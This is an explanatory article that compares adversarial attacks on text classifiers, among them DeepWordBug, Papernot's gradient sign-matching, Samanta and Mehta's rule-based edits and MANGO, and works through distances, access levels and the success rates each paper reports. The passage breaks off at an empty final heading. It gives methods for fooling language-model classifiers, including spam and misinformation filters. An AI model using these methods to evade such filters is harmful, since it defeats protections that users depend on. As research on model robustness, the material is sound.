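# How adversarial text attacks differ: attacker access, distance measures, search spaces and kinds of edit

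## The four choices that define a text attack

An adversarial text attack deliberately changes a text so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it but a person still reads it the same way. The usual targets are text classifiers, which sort texts into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or favourable and unfavourable reviews. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, give the example of changing "heart" to "herat" in "this film has a special place in my heart". Most readers will recognise the intended word, but a classifier that looks words up in a dictionary will probably not find "herat" there, so it loses whatever "heart" contributed to its decision.

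Research on such attacks goes back to work on spam filters in the mid-2000s. In 2005 Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek described the Good Word attack, which adds harmless words to a spam message until the filter lets it through. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small to see could make neural networks misclassify images, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from the image research that followed.

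Published text attacks differ in what the attacker can see of the target model, how the attacker measures the size of a change, whether the search runs over texts or vectors of numbers, and how the attacker edits the words. Gao and colleagues used these four choices as the columns of a table comparing their own attack, DeepWordBug, with two earlier ones.

### The formal definition, and where it stops fitting

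Write F for the classifier, x for the original input and x′ for the altered one. In the form that Gao and colleagues take over from image research, x′ is an adversarial example if

x′ = x + Δx, with ‖Δx‖ < ε and F(x′) ≠ F(x).

Here Δx is the change, ‖Δx‖ is its size under a chosen distance measure, and ε (epsilon) is the budget, the largest change the attacker may make. An attacker who wants one particular wrong class t replaces the last condition with F(x′) = t. This is a targeted attack, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. The two are equivalent when there are only two classes.

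Other papers, such as *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), instead look for the smallest change that alters the output. With a fixed budget, experiments naturally report the attack success rate, the share of attacked texts for which the attack reaches its goal. If the attacker keeps editing until the predicted class changes, the success rate may be close to 100% by design, so the informative number is how much of the text had to change.

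Neither version mentions the correct answer. For images, keeping ε small ensures that the correct answer stays the same. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits and so discard any difference below 1/255 of the brightness range. In one demonstration they changed each pixel value by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and a well-known image classifier changed its answer even though the picture clearly still showed the same thing.

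A small change to a text, however, can change the correct answer. Deleting one "not" can reverse the meaning of a review, as Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) note in *Generating Textual Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Models*. Gao and colleagues similarly object that the Good Word attack may add so many innocent words to a spam message that it is no longer spam, and the filter is right to let it through. For text, the definition therefore needs a clause that the formula leaves out. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output *although the correct answer should not have changed*.

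The plus sign is also a problem. An attacker can add 3 to a pixel value and still have a valid image, provided the result is a whole number from 0 to 255, but adding 3 to the word "heart" is meaningless. Later authors have mostly kept the formula and loosened its terms. Zhang and colleagues require only that some distance D(x, x′) stay below ε. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) uses G(x, x′) ≤ ε, where G is a "proxy function" for how noticeable the change is. Both versions leave open the choice of D or G, which is the hard part.

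### Tokens, one-hot vectors and embeddings

Neural networks compute with numbers, so software first splits a text into tokens, the units the model processes. A token may be a character, part of a word or a whole word, depending on the model. Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers.

The simplest choice is a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the token's position and 0 everywhere else. With a dictionary of 10,000 words, "heart" becomes a list of 10,000 numbers, 9,999 of them zero. One-hot vectors identify words but hold no information about their meaning. Replacing one word with another always changes exactly two coordinates, one from 1 to 0 and one from 0 to 1, so swapping "good" for "decent" is as large a change as swapping "good" for "terrible".

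An embedding is a much shorter vector of real numbers that the model uses to represent a token. Training tends to give similar embeddings to words that occur in similar contexts. Papernot and colleagues attacked a film-review classifier whose dictionary had 10,000 words, each with an embedding of 128 coordinates. Words outside the dictionary all shared one entry, usually called "unknown".

With word embeddings, an attacker can add 0.1 to any coordinate, but the result will almost never correspond to a word, because a dictionary of 10,000 words occupies only 10,000 points in a continuous 128-dimensional space. Papernot and colleagues could not move a word's coordinates to arbitrary values the way one moves a pixel, because "the set of legitimate word embeddings is finite".

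An attacker can search in input space, the set of actual texts, by trying edits one by one. Alternatively, the attacker can use calculus to search in embedding space and then return to text by projection, which replaces the computed point with the real token closest to it under a stated rule. The choice of rule matters because a word can be close in embedding space without meaning the same thing.

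### Measuring the size of a change

Four distances recur in this literature. Three of them compare two vectors x and x′ with d coordinates each:

- L0 distance = the number of positions i at which x′ᵢ ≠ xᵢ
- L2 distance = √( (x′₁ − x₁)² + … + (x′_d − x_d)² )
- L-infinity distance = the largest of |x′₁ − x₁|, …, |x′_d − x_d|

An L0 budget limits how many positions the attacker can change, but not how much each one changes. An L-infinity budget limits the size of the change at each position, so the attacker can change every position slightly. An L2 budget limits the ordinary straight-line distance, which depends on both the number and the size of the changes. Researchers also apply L0 directly to text, where it counts the words or characters that differ.

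Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, compares two strings. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of single characters that turns one string into the other. Let e(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of one string and the first j characters of the other. Then e(i, 0) = i, e(0, j) = j, and

e(i, j) = the smallest of e(i−1, j) + 1, e(i, j−1) + 1 and e(i−1, j−1) + c,

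where c is 0 if the two characters at i and j match and 1 if they do not.

Suppose a toy model with two-dimensional embeddings represents "heart" by (0.2, −0.5) and "herat", which it treats as an unknown word, by (0.9, 0.1). One word differs, so the L0 distance counted in words is 1. The edit distance is 2, because Levenshtein distance doesn't count a swap of neighbouring letters as a single edit, so the change requires either substituting both letters or deleting the "a" and reinserting it after the "r". The vector changes by 0.7 in one coordinate and 0.6 in the other, so the L2 distance is √(0.49 + 0.36) ≈ 0.92 and the L-infinity distance is 0.7.

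| Measure | "heart" to "herat" |
|---|---|
| Words that differ (L0) | 1 |
| Edit distance | 2 |
| L2 distance between embeddings | 0.92 |
| L-infinity distance between embeddings | 0.7 |

These numbers cannot be converted into one another. Had the attacker typed "hexrt" instead, the edit distance would have been 1, but the model would have received the same "unknown" token and the vector would have moved the same distance. (Herat is also a city in Afghanistan, so a large dictionary might contain it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a misspelling can match a real word, but expect this to be rare.) Edit distance also differs from L0 counted in characters. Deleting the "e" from "heart" is one edit, but it shifts every later letter, so a position-by-position comparison of "heart" with "hart" gives four mismatches.

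### What the attacker can see

Attackers also differ in how much they learn from the target model. Those with white-box access, who learn the most, can read the model's parameters and compute gradients. A gradient here is a list of slopes, one per input coordinate, showing how fast the model's loss (a number that measures how wrong its output is) would rise if that coordinate increased slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the parameters, whereas an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses gradients to adjust the input.

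With score access, the attacker can only send inputs to the target model and read back a probability for each class. Each input sent is a query. The attacker can still estimate how much a word matters by removing it and comparing the scores. If a review scores 0.93 positive with the word and 0.71 without it, the word added 0.22 to the score.

With label-only (or hard-label) access, the model returns only the predicted class. If the attacker removes the same word, the model returns "positive" both before and after the removal, so the attacker learns only that the class did not change.

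The least informed attacker sends no queries to the target. He trains or obtains a different model for the same task, attacks that one, and hopes that the resulting examples also fool the target. Researchers call this transfer. It often works, but less well than attacking the target directly. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it with two networks that recognise handwritten digits, an ordinary one and one trained to resist attack. Examples made on the resistant network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time, while examples made directly on an ordinary network fooled it 89.4% of the time. An attacker can also combine transfer with queries by using labels from the target to train a substitute model and then carrying out a white-box attack on the substitute.

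The names for these levels are used inconsistently. Gao and colleagues call DeepWordBug a black-box attack, meaning that it needs no parameters or gradients, but it does need scores. Its rule for finding important words subtracts one output of F from another, which makes sense only if F returns a number, although the paper formally defines F as returning a class. In *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, Belinkov and Glass (2018) also call it a black-box attack but note that it depends on the prediction score.

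By contrast, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, reserve "black-box" for attackers who see only final predictions, and they list DeepWordBug as grey-box. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, also use "grey-box" for attacks that read probabilities. Wang and Lin (2025) still use the older division into white-box and black-box. Two papers may therefore both report a black-box attack when one attacker sees a probability for every class and the other sees only the predicted label, so it is safer to state what the model returns.

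### The fast gradient sign method

One technique from image research lies behind much of the early work on text. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted a cheap way to find adversarial images under an L-infinity budget, and proposed the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, θ is the model's parameters, y is the correct answer, and ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) writes out the sign function, which turns each positive value in the gradient into +1 and each negative value into −1, and leaves zeros unchanged.

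The method follows from a straight-line approximation of the loss. For a small change η, the loss rises by about η₁g₁ + … + η_d g_d, where the g's are the entries of the gradient. An L-infinity budget limits each ηᵢ separately to the range from −ε to ε, so the attacker can maximise each term on its own by moving that coordinate the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Every coordinate with a nonzero slope therefore moves by exactly ε, however steep the slope, and the step's L-infinity size, which is the largest change in any coordinate, is ε.

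Suppose "heart" has the vector (0.2, −0.5), the loss gradient there is (3, −0.1), and ε is 0.1. The method moves the vector to (0.3, −0.6). The second coordinate moves as far as the first, although it affects the loss thirty times less, because the formula uses only the sign of the gradient. The sign comes from choosing the L-infinity distance, and other distances give different best steps. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) describes two of them. Under an L2 limit, the best step follows the gradient itself, which here gives about (0.14, −0.005) for a step of the same straight-line length. Under a limit on the sum of the sizes of the changes (the L1 distance), the best step puts the whole change into the coordinates with the most impact.

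This choice works well for images because they have many pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues show that in a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the step shifts the output by εmn. That shift grows with n, while the L-infinity size of the change stays at ε.

A text attacker can compute the same step on embeddings, but the result, (0.3, −0.6), probably isn't any word's vector, so the attacker must then project it onto the nearest real word. If that word is still "heart", the projection undoes the step.

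### The original comparison

Gao et al. compared DeepWordBug with the attacks of Papernot et al. and of Samanta and Mehta (*Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, 2017). The first four entries in each row below follow Gao et al.'s table. The last column adds the rule for selecting words, which they give only in the text.

| Attack | Adversary | Distance | Space | Modification | Word selection |
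|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (Gao and colleagues) | Black-box | Edit distance (L0) | Input space | Swapping two characters | Highest importance score, from queries |
| Papernot and colleagues | White-box | L-infinity | Embedding space | Gradient plus projection | Random |
| Samanta and Mehta | White-box | Number of words modified (L0) | Input space | Complicated, driven by linguistic rules | Ranked by gradient |

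Gao and colleagues interpret the word selection as random. The algorithm that Papernot and colleagues published includes a step for selecting a word but no rule for choosing which one.

The entries within a column of the table may not all measure the same thing. Under "adversary", it is unclear whether an entry records what the attacker could see or what the attack used, and for which step. An attack can use a gradient to help choose the word to replace, its replacement, or both.

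The distances are measured in characters, embedding coordinates or words. A distance can be a hard limit, a quantity the attacker tries to keep low, or a property of only one intermediate step. For an attack that ends in projection, readers need to check whether "L-infinity" describes the computed vector or the word that finally appears in the text.

"Space" is similarly ambiguous. It could mean where an attack searches or what it outputs, and all three attacks output readable text wherever they search. The entries under "modification" describe different kinds of thing: swapping two characters is an edit, gradient plus projection is a procedure for finding a replacement word, and "complicated" is a judgment of the method.

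Gao and colleagues left out a column for how an attack selects the words to edit, though they varied this choice in their own experiment. They tested DeepWordBug against two baselines, one that picked words at random and one that picked them by gradient, and applied the same character edits in all three cases.

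## Papernot and colleagues, 2016: gradient signs in embedding space

Papernot and colleagues attacked a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. Gradient attacks on images already existed, but recurrent text models presented two new difficulties. Their connections form loops, which prevent the usual calculation of gradients. Each replacement must also be a dictionary word, even if no word lies in the direction the gradient points.

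They handled the loops with a standard technique called unfolding. They devised their own rule for choosing replacement words, and several later papers describe it inaccurately.

### Computing the gradient through a recurrent network

In the simplest recurrent network, the summary after word t is a number h(t), computed from the previous summary and the current input x(t):

h(t) = tanh(w · h(t−1) + w_in · x(t) + b)

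The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and w, w_in and b are parameters that the network learned in training. Unfolding means writing out a separate copy of this formula for each word. For a three-word text, h(3) depends on h(2), which depends on h(1), and no loop remains. The ordinary chain rule of calculus then shows how strongly the final output y = w_out · h(3) + b_y depends on the first word:

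∂y/∂x(1) = w_out · (1 − h(3)²) · w · (1 − h(2)²) · w · (1 − h(1)²) · w_in

Each factor is the slope of one link between the first word and the output (the slope of tanh is 1 − h²).

The film-review classifier was an LSTM, a more elaborate recurrent network with a memory cell that helps it retain information over long sequences. It averaged the cell's outputs over the whole review, then gave the probabilities of "negative" and "positive". The same principle applies, and standard software can compute the derivatives.

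The result is a Jacobian, a table with the slope of every output with respect to every input. Each word is a vector of 128 coordinates, so a 71-word review has 9,088 slopes per class. Papernot and colleagues needed only the slopes for the class that the model currently predicted, since with two classes, lowering the probability of one raises the other. They used the slopes of the model's raw scores, before conversion to probabilities, because these are more stable. Lowering the raw score for one class does not guarantee a lower probability, since the other score may fall too, but the attack checks the model's prediction after every edit.

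### Choosing the replacement word

The attack then runs as follows:

1. Record the class y that the model predicts for the original review.
2. Select a word in the review.
3. For each word in the dictionary, subtract its embedding from the embedding of the selected word, and note whether each coordinate of the difference is positive or negative.
4. Replace the selected word with the dictionary word whose signs best match the signs of the Jacobian for class y.
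5. Run the classifier on the new text. If it still predicts y, return to step 2.

The order of subtraction matters because the attacker wants to lower the score of class y. Where the slope is positive, raising the coordinate would raise that score, so the new word should have a lower value there, which makes "original minus candidate" positive.

In symbols, the attack picks the word z that minimises

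‖sgn(x*[i] − z) − sgn(J(x)[i, y])‖

where x* is the text as edited so far, i is the position of the selected word and J(x) is the Jacobian. Papernot and colleagues do not specify which distance the bars stand for. Leaving aside zeros, a matching sign contributes 0 and a mismatch contributes 2, so the L2 distance ranks candidates by their number of mismatches. The L-infinity distance would be almost useless here, because a candidate with one wrong sign would score the same as a candidate with 127.

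In a three-coordinate example, the original word's embedding is (0.5, 0.1, −0.3), and the desired signs of the original minus the candidate are (+, −, +).

| Candidate | Embedding | Original minus candidate | Matching signs | L-infinity distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.4, 0.3, −0.9) | (0.1, −0.2, 0.6) | 3 of 3 | 0.6 |
| B | (0.6, 0.0, −0.35) | (−0.1, 0.1, 0.05) | 1 of 3 | 0.1 |

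The rule picks A, although A is six times as far away as B. This is sensible if the only goal is to change the prediction. If the three slopes are 1, −1 and 1, a straight-line approximation predicts that A will lower the current class's score by 0.9 and B will raise it by 0.15.

But the rule checks only signs, so it neither limits the size of a change nor favours changes large enough to matter. A third candidate at (0.49, 0.11, −0.31) would also match all three signs and tie with A, even though the same approximation predicts that it would lower the score by only 0.03.

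With 128 coordinates, it is unlikely that any word will match every sign. If each sign had an independent 50% chance of matching, the best of 10,000 words would match around 85 of the 128. Trained embeddings are not random, so the real figure could be quite different, but the chosen word will generally only partly follow the wanted direction.

The published algorithm also uses the Jacobian of the original review for every replacement. The effect of changing one word depends on the words around it, so this Jacobian becomes less accurate as edits accumulate. Recomputing it after each replacement would take more computation but guide the attacker better.

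### Nine words in seventy-one

Papernot and colleagues ran the attack on about 2,000 film reviews averaging 71.06 words. Replacing an average of 9.18 words per review, roughly one in eight, made the classifier get every review wrong.

The attack stops only when the prediction changes, so its 100% error rate follows from its design. The experiment did not compare the number of replacements with what random replacement or a competing attack would need, so it is hard to say how much the gradient contributed to the result.

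The attacked reviews were the same ones the model had trained on. Before any attack, the model classified all of them correctly, but only 78.21% of the 500 test reviews. This gap is a sign of overfitting, where a model learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones.

The figure of 9.18 words describes reviews the model had already seen, and the number for new reviews could be higher or lower. An overfitted model may depend on incidental words that are easy to disturb, which would make training reviews easier to attack. But Gaiński and Bałazy (2023), in *Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far*, deliberately attacked training texts because they considered them more challenging targets.

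The paper's one example of an altered review begins with "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night." The attack replaces "I" with "Excellent", which changes the model's answer from negative to positive. Replacing one word is the smallest possible change at the word level, but the character edit distance is 9 and the new sentence is ungrammatical. A reader would notice the edit at once, but the example still meets the definition of an adversarial example because the reader would probably still understand that the reviewer disliked the film.

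It is less clear that longer reviews still meet the definition after nine such edits. Papernot and colleagues observed that the algorithm inserts words with strongly positive connotations. This resembles the Good Word attack on spam filters, but uses a gradient to choose the words. The same objection applies, because enough praise may change what the review says. The team reported no test of whether human readers still recognised the original opinion, and left grammar and meaning to future work.

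A second experiment shows how much of the difficulty of attacking text comes from having to choose words from a dictionary. The recurrent network in this experiment turned sequences of numbers into other sequences of numbers. The attackers altered two chosen output values by making large changes to two input values. Any real number was a legitimate input, so they could apply the changes directly without searching for a matching word. They only illustrated this attack and gave no success rate.

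### Why "L-infinity" is the wrong label for the change

Gao and colleagues' comparison table lists the distance for this attack as L-infinity. The label is understandable because the attack uses only the signs of the slopes, as the fast gradient sign method does, and taking signs gives the best step under an L-infinity budget.

However, Papernot and colleagues' algorithm has no such budget. To enforce one, they would have had to discard every candidate with a coordinate more than ε away from the original before comparing signs. With ε = 0.2, that would eliminate candidate A in the example above. They report no L-infinity distances for the altered reviews, only the number of words changed, which is an L0 distance. They also suggest "the number of sequence steps perturbed" as a way to compare input sequences.

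The Jacobian part of the method comes from a different source, an earlier attack on images by Papernot and others, which Gao and colleagues cite as an example of an attack with an L0 limit. "L-infinity" thus refers to the source of one heuristic within the attack. If the distance column is supposed to show how the size of the final change is measured, the entry should be the number of words modified, with a note that the attack sets no maximum. The table gives the same measure for Samanta and Mehta's attack, so the two attacks would not differ in this column.

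Gao and colleagues also describe the procedure differently from the published algorithm. In their account, the attacker picks a word at random, moves its vector by the fast gradient sign method, and replaces the word with the one whose vector is nearest to the new point by Euclidean (L2) distance. This nearest-word rule can select a different word than sign matching would.

In the same example, the sign step moves the original word's embedding by ε in each coordinate, in the direction (−, +, −). The table gives the Euclidean distance from the resulting point to each word.

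| Step size ε | New point | To the original | To A | To B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.4, 0.2, −0.4) | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | (0.2, 0.4, −0.6) | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

With the smaller step, the nearest word is the original, so the text doesn't change. If the attacker excludes the original, the nearest word is B, which pushes the prediction the wrong way. The nearest word is A only with the larger step. The nearest-word rule therefore depends on the step size ε, whereas the sign-matching rule has no step size and picks A.

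Gao and colleagues criticize the attack because words close together in embedding space may be unrelated in meaning. This is a fair objection to nearest-word replacement. Sign matching is even less likely to preserve meaning, because it doesn't favor close words.

Later papers repeat the simplified account. Belinkov and Glass cite the attack as an example of searching for the closest word embedding, and Huq and Pervin (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*, describe it as the fast gradient sign method applied to randomly chosen words. They add that the altered sentences lose their meaning and grammar, which is a reasonable concern under either description.

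The table correctly lists the attack as "white-box", since the attacker needs the model's architecture and parameters. The label "embedding space" applies only to the slopes and sign comparisons, because the algorithm tries only texts made of dictionary words and never constructs a point between words.

### What later attacks changed

Gong and colleagues (2018) later built the attack that Gao and colleagues described. In *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods*, they searched for adversarial points in embedding space and then reconstructed a text by nearest-neighbour search. They used two methods from image research, a fast gradient step and DeepFool, which repeatedly looks for the shortest route across the boundary between classes. They judged the results by Word Mover's Distance, which measures how far the words of one text must move in embedding space to become the words of another. They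 reported high-quality adversarial texts only a few words different from the originals, but withdrew the paper two days after posting it because it lacked "some crucial details", so their results need support from elsewhere.

*TextBugger* (2018), which introduced a rival attack of the same name, independently tested the fast gradient sign method followed by nearest-neighbour search. On two sets of film reviews and three types of classifier, this method succeeded on 25.0% to 41.1% of texts. DeepFool followed by the same search succeeded on 23.9% to 35.2%. Changing random words succeeded on less than 3%, so the gradient clearly helped, but the TextBugger attack reached 80.2% to 95.2%. That attack can also misspell words, so the nearest-neighbour search may not explain the whole gap. These rates are compatible with the 100% that Papernot and colleagues reported, because their attack kept replacing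 words until it succeeded.

Projection can be improved by taking account of the available words before perturbing an embedding. The training method in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) does this by restricting each perturbation to combinations of the directions from a word to its nearest neighbours, as *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) explains. To produce an actual text, the researchers found the word with the largest perturbation and replaced it with the word that best matched that perturbation. In one case, changing "this" to "that" turned a negative prediction positive without altering the meaning. Like Papernot and colleagues' rule, this method links a direction to a word, but it builds the direction from nearby words.

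Another option is to skip the intermediate point. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) describes a search for short phrases that cause errors when added to many inputs. The researchers tried a small gradient step followed by a Euclidean nearest-neighbour search, "roughly following" Papernot and colleagues. They found that the search converged faster when they used the gradient to estimate the effect of each replacement directly, much as HotFlip had done for character swaps in 2017. This estimate takes into account the sizes of the slopes and of the differences between words, which sign matching discards.

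More recent attacks postpone the choice of words. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) introduced GBDA, which uses gradients to adjust a probability distribution over texts, then draws texts from it until one fools the model. The quantity that GBDA minimises includes penalties for unnatural wording and for departing from the original meaning, neither of which Papernot and colleagues considered in their search.

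Gaiński and Bałazy measured how much weaker an attack can become when it converts every position to a word at once. Their attack, MANGO, represents each position in the text as a mixture of tokens, for example 70% "good" and 30% "fine", and feeds the model the corresponding mixture of embeddings. After adjusting the mixtures by gradient, it picks the position where the mixture is least concentrated on a single token, tests several tokens there and fixes the best one. It then readjusts the remaining mixtures before fixing the next token.

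They compared MANGO with a naive version that had the same objective but fixed all tokens in one step. The target was BERT, a widely used language model, trained to classify texts. On news articles, the naive attack reduced the model's accuracy from 99.6% to 43.7%, while MANGO reduced it to 2.7%. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 30.5% with the naive attack and to 0.3% with MANGO. In a closer look at nine film reviews, the naive version had found the better solution before it converted the mixtures into words, but it lost all of that advantage in the conversion, and MANGO finished well ahead. MANGO also needed more queries, averaging 1,647 per film review compared with about 100 for the naive version.

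Papernot and colleagues also settled on one word at a time and checked the prediction after each replacement. MANGO adds a step by recalculating the gradient after each choice, so that later choices can compensate for the damage done by earlier ones.

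## Samanta and Mehta, 2017: ranking words by gradient and editing by linguistic rules

Papernot and colleagues gave no rule for choosing which word to change, and their replacements often left the sentence ungrammatical. Samanta and Mehta tried to fix both problems. Their attack ranks the words of a text by how much each one supports the predicted class. It works down the ranking, deleting, inserting or replacing words according to their part of speech, until the prediction changes.

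### The earlier attack by Liang and colleagues

The three kinds of edit come from *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017). One of the classifiers they attacked sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, such as companies, buildings and films. Liang and colleagues chose what to insert by computing gradients for every training text and collecting the phrases that most often mattered for each class. They then computed gradients for the text under attack to find where to edit it. The top phrase for buildings was "historic". Inserting that one word into an entry on the Uganda Securities Exchange changed the classifier's answer from company (99.7% probability) to building (88.6%).

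The classifier labeled an entry on a light aircraft as a film after the attackers added a false sentence about the plane appearing in a romantic movie. They also used common misspellings, such as "flim" for "film", and removed inessential adjectives and adverbs.

Liang and colleagues also found the important words without gradients, by blanking out each word in turn and recording how far the class probability fell. This requires access only to the model's scores. About 80% of the phrases they found for insertion were the same with either method.

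In one test, 23 students classified the altered texts as accurately as the originals (94.8% and 94.2%). They marked 240 places as modified, and only 12 of those marks were right. But a person had helped write each alteration, which took about 15 minutes per text. Samanta and Mehta's rules need no human writer, so this result doesn't apply to them.

### Two ways to score a word

Samanta and Mehta first define a word's contribution by deleting it. Let p(y | s) be the probability that the model gives to class y for text s, and let s∖w be the text without the word w. If the model still predicts y after the deletion, the contribution is

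C(w, y) = p(y | s) − p(y | s∖w).

If the deletion changes the prediction from y to another class z, it is

C(w, y) = p(y | s) + p(z | s∖w).

Suppose a model calls a review positive with probability 0.60. Deleting one word lowers this to 0.52, so that word scores 0.60 − 0.52 = 0.08. Deleting another lowers it to 0.45. The model now calls the review negative with probability 0.55, and that word scores 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.15. With two classes, a word whose deletion changes the prediction always scores at least 1 and any other word at most 0.5, so the words that can change the prediction by themselves rank first.

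A text of n words needs n + 1 queries, one for the original and one for each deletion. Samanta and Mehta tested the attack on IMDB film reviews, which average 231 words according to Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*. To save time on long texts, they replaced the deletion score with a gradient:

C(w, y) = −∂J/∂w,

where J is the model's loss for class y. They describe the model's inputs as counts of how often each word occurs, which makes it easy to see why the shortcut might work. Deleting a word that occurs once lowers its count by 1. On a straight-line approximation, the loss then changes by −1 times the slope, which is exactly C. A high score predicts that deleting the word would make the model much less confident in class y. One gradient calculation scores every word, though the prediction may be poor if the loss curves sharply between a count of 1 and a count of 0.

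This shortcut makes the attack white-box. An attacker with access only to the model's scores could instead rank words by deleting them, as Liang and colleagues did by blanking them out, and test replacements by querying the model. Huq and Pervin list Liang and colleagues' attack as both white-box and black-box but Samanta and Mehta's as white-box only, although the deletion score would justify both labels there too.

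In *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, Soll, Hinz and colleagues (2019) found some evidence that the exact gradient matters little. They ran their own version of the attack against networks trained by defensive distillation, a method that makes gradients less useful to attackers. The attack succeeded on 96% to 98% of texts with or without the defence. Their explanation is that the attack uses gradients only to rank words and never adds them to the input.

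### The edit rules

The attack ranks the words once, at the start, and then applies these rules to each word in turn:

1. If the word is an adverb with a high score, delete it.
2. Otherwise, take from a pool of candidates the one that contributes least to the current class. If the original word is an adjective and the candidate is an adverb, insert the candidate before the adjective.
3. In all other cases, replace the word with the candidate.

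The attack checks the prediction after each edit and stops once the class has changed. It edits the most important words first to keep the number of edits low, but it sets no maximum, and this greedy order does not guarantee the fewest edits.

Samanta and Mehta delete adverbs because a sentence usually stays grammatical without them. They require the adverb to have a "considerably high" score but give no threshold. They also make no exception for adverbs such as "never", whose removal can reverse a sentence's meaning.

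The candidate pool has three sources. The first is synonyms, such as "nice" or "decent" for "good". The second is typos that are also real words, such as "god" or "goods", which a spell checker will not flag. The third is genre-specific keywords, whose sentiment depends on the kind of film being reviewed. For example, "hilarious" is praise in a review of a comedy but probably criticism in a review of a horror film.

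To find these keywords, Samanta and Mehta compare term frequencies, meaning how often each word occurs in the reviews of each class. A word is distinctive of a class if it is frequent there and rare in the other class. They make one pair of lists, positive and negative, for the whole collection and another pair for each genre. When the attack edits a negative horror review, it adds to the pool the words that are distinctive of negative reviews within horror but of positive reviews overall. In symbols, for a text of class i and genre k, the pool gains

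δⱼ ∩ δᵢ,ₖ,

where δⱼ is the overall list for the opposite class j and δᵢ,ₖ is the list for the text's own class within its genre. The classifier does not know the genre, so "hilarious" should push it towards "positive", while a reader would still recognise the complaint.

A keyword can replace a word only if both have the same part of speech. If they differ, the attack tries the next-best candidate. This check does not apply to synonyms or typos. Because the attack ranks candidates by how strongly they oppose the current class, it tends to choose a word with the opposite sentiment over a mild synonym.

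### Results on film reviews and tweets

Samanta and Mehta attacked two convolutional neural networks, which detect local patterns in their input. One classified reviews of action films, comedies and dramas as positive or negative. The other predicted from a tweet and its author's profile description whether the author was male or female. They ran the film-review attack with and without the genre keywords.

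| | Reviews, with keywords | Reviews, without keywords | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original texts | 74.53% | 74.53% | 63.43% |
| Accuracy on altered texts | 32.55% | 57.31% | 50.10% |
| Texts altered successfully | 90.64% | 42.76% | 58.53% |
| Average similarity to the original | 0.9164 | 0.9732 | 0.972 |
| After retraining: accuracy on original texts | 78.00% | 78.81% | 61.68% |
| After retraining: accuracy on altered texts | 78.46% | 78.21% | 60.07% |

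The keywords more than doubled the share of reviews that the attack could alter successfully. With them, the success rate was 90.64%, yet the model's accuracy was still 32.55%, probably because the attack also edited reviews that the model had already misclassified. With two classes, changing a wrong prediction makes it right. If every successful alteration changed the prediction, about 66% of all test reviews went from right to wrong and about 24% went from wrong to right. Only the first group can be adversarial examples. Among the reviews that the model originally got right, the success rate would be about 89% with keywords and 40% without.

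The similarity scores, computed with the language-processing toolbox spaCy, cover only successful alterations. The two film-review averages therefore describe different sets of reviews, and the set with keywords probably includes harder cases that needed more edits. The loss of meaning caused by the keywords could be larger or smaller than the gap between 0.9732 and 0.9164.

Retraining on altered training texts almost closed the accuracy gap between original and altered test texts. Samanta and Mehta report no fresh attack on the retrained models, so the result shows only that the models learned to handle this set of alterations. A new attack on them might still succeed. Soll and colleagues note that this kind of retraining sometimes helps against the attack that produced the examples but fails against other attacks.

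Soll and colleagues' version of the attack did better than the original. They had no genres to work with, so they used words that appeared in only one class of the training texts. The attack succeeded on 98.2% of news articles, with a median of 2 changes, and on 98.4% of Amazon film reviews, with a median of 3. The mean for the reviews was 14.76 changes because a few needed very many.

### The comparison with "TextFool"

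Samanta and Mehta also compared their attack with Liang and colleagues' method, which they called TextFool. TextFool successfully altered only 0.64% of the film reviews and lowered accuracy from 74.53% to 74.13%. On tweets, accuracy fell from 63.43% to 63.23%. They reported the share of altered tweets as 0.03, which is apparently a fraction (3%), since 0.03% of the 2,004 test tweets would be less than one tweet.

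These numbers are weak evidence of how well Liang and colleagues' original method worked. Samanta and Mehta had to write their own version and warned that it might not be exact, because the original paper did not fully explain how to choose and use the phrases. An automatic version would also lack the human help that Liang and colleagues relied on for insertions such as the invented film appearance.

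The name adds to the confusion because it matches that of Bogdan Kulynych's program *textfool* (2017), which Samanta and Mehta cite as following Liang and colleagues' ideas. According to its documentation, the program is unrelated to Liang and colleagues' paper and uses a different technique, replacing words with synonyms. The documentation gives a success rate of about 17% on a classifier that predicts gender from tweets.

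### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

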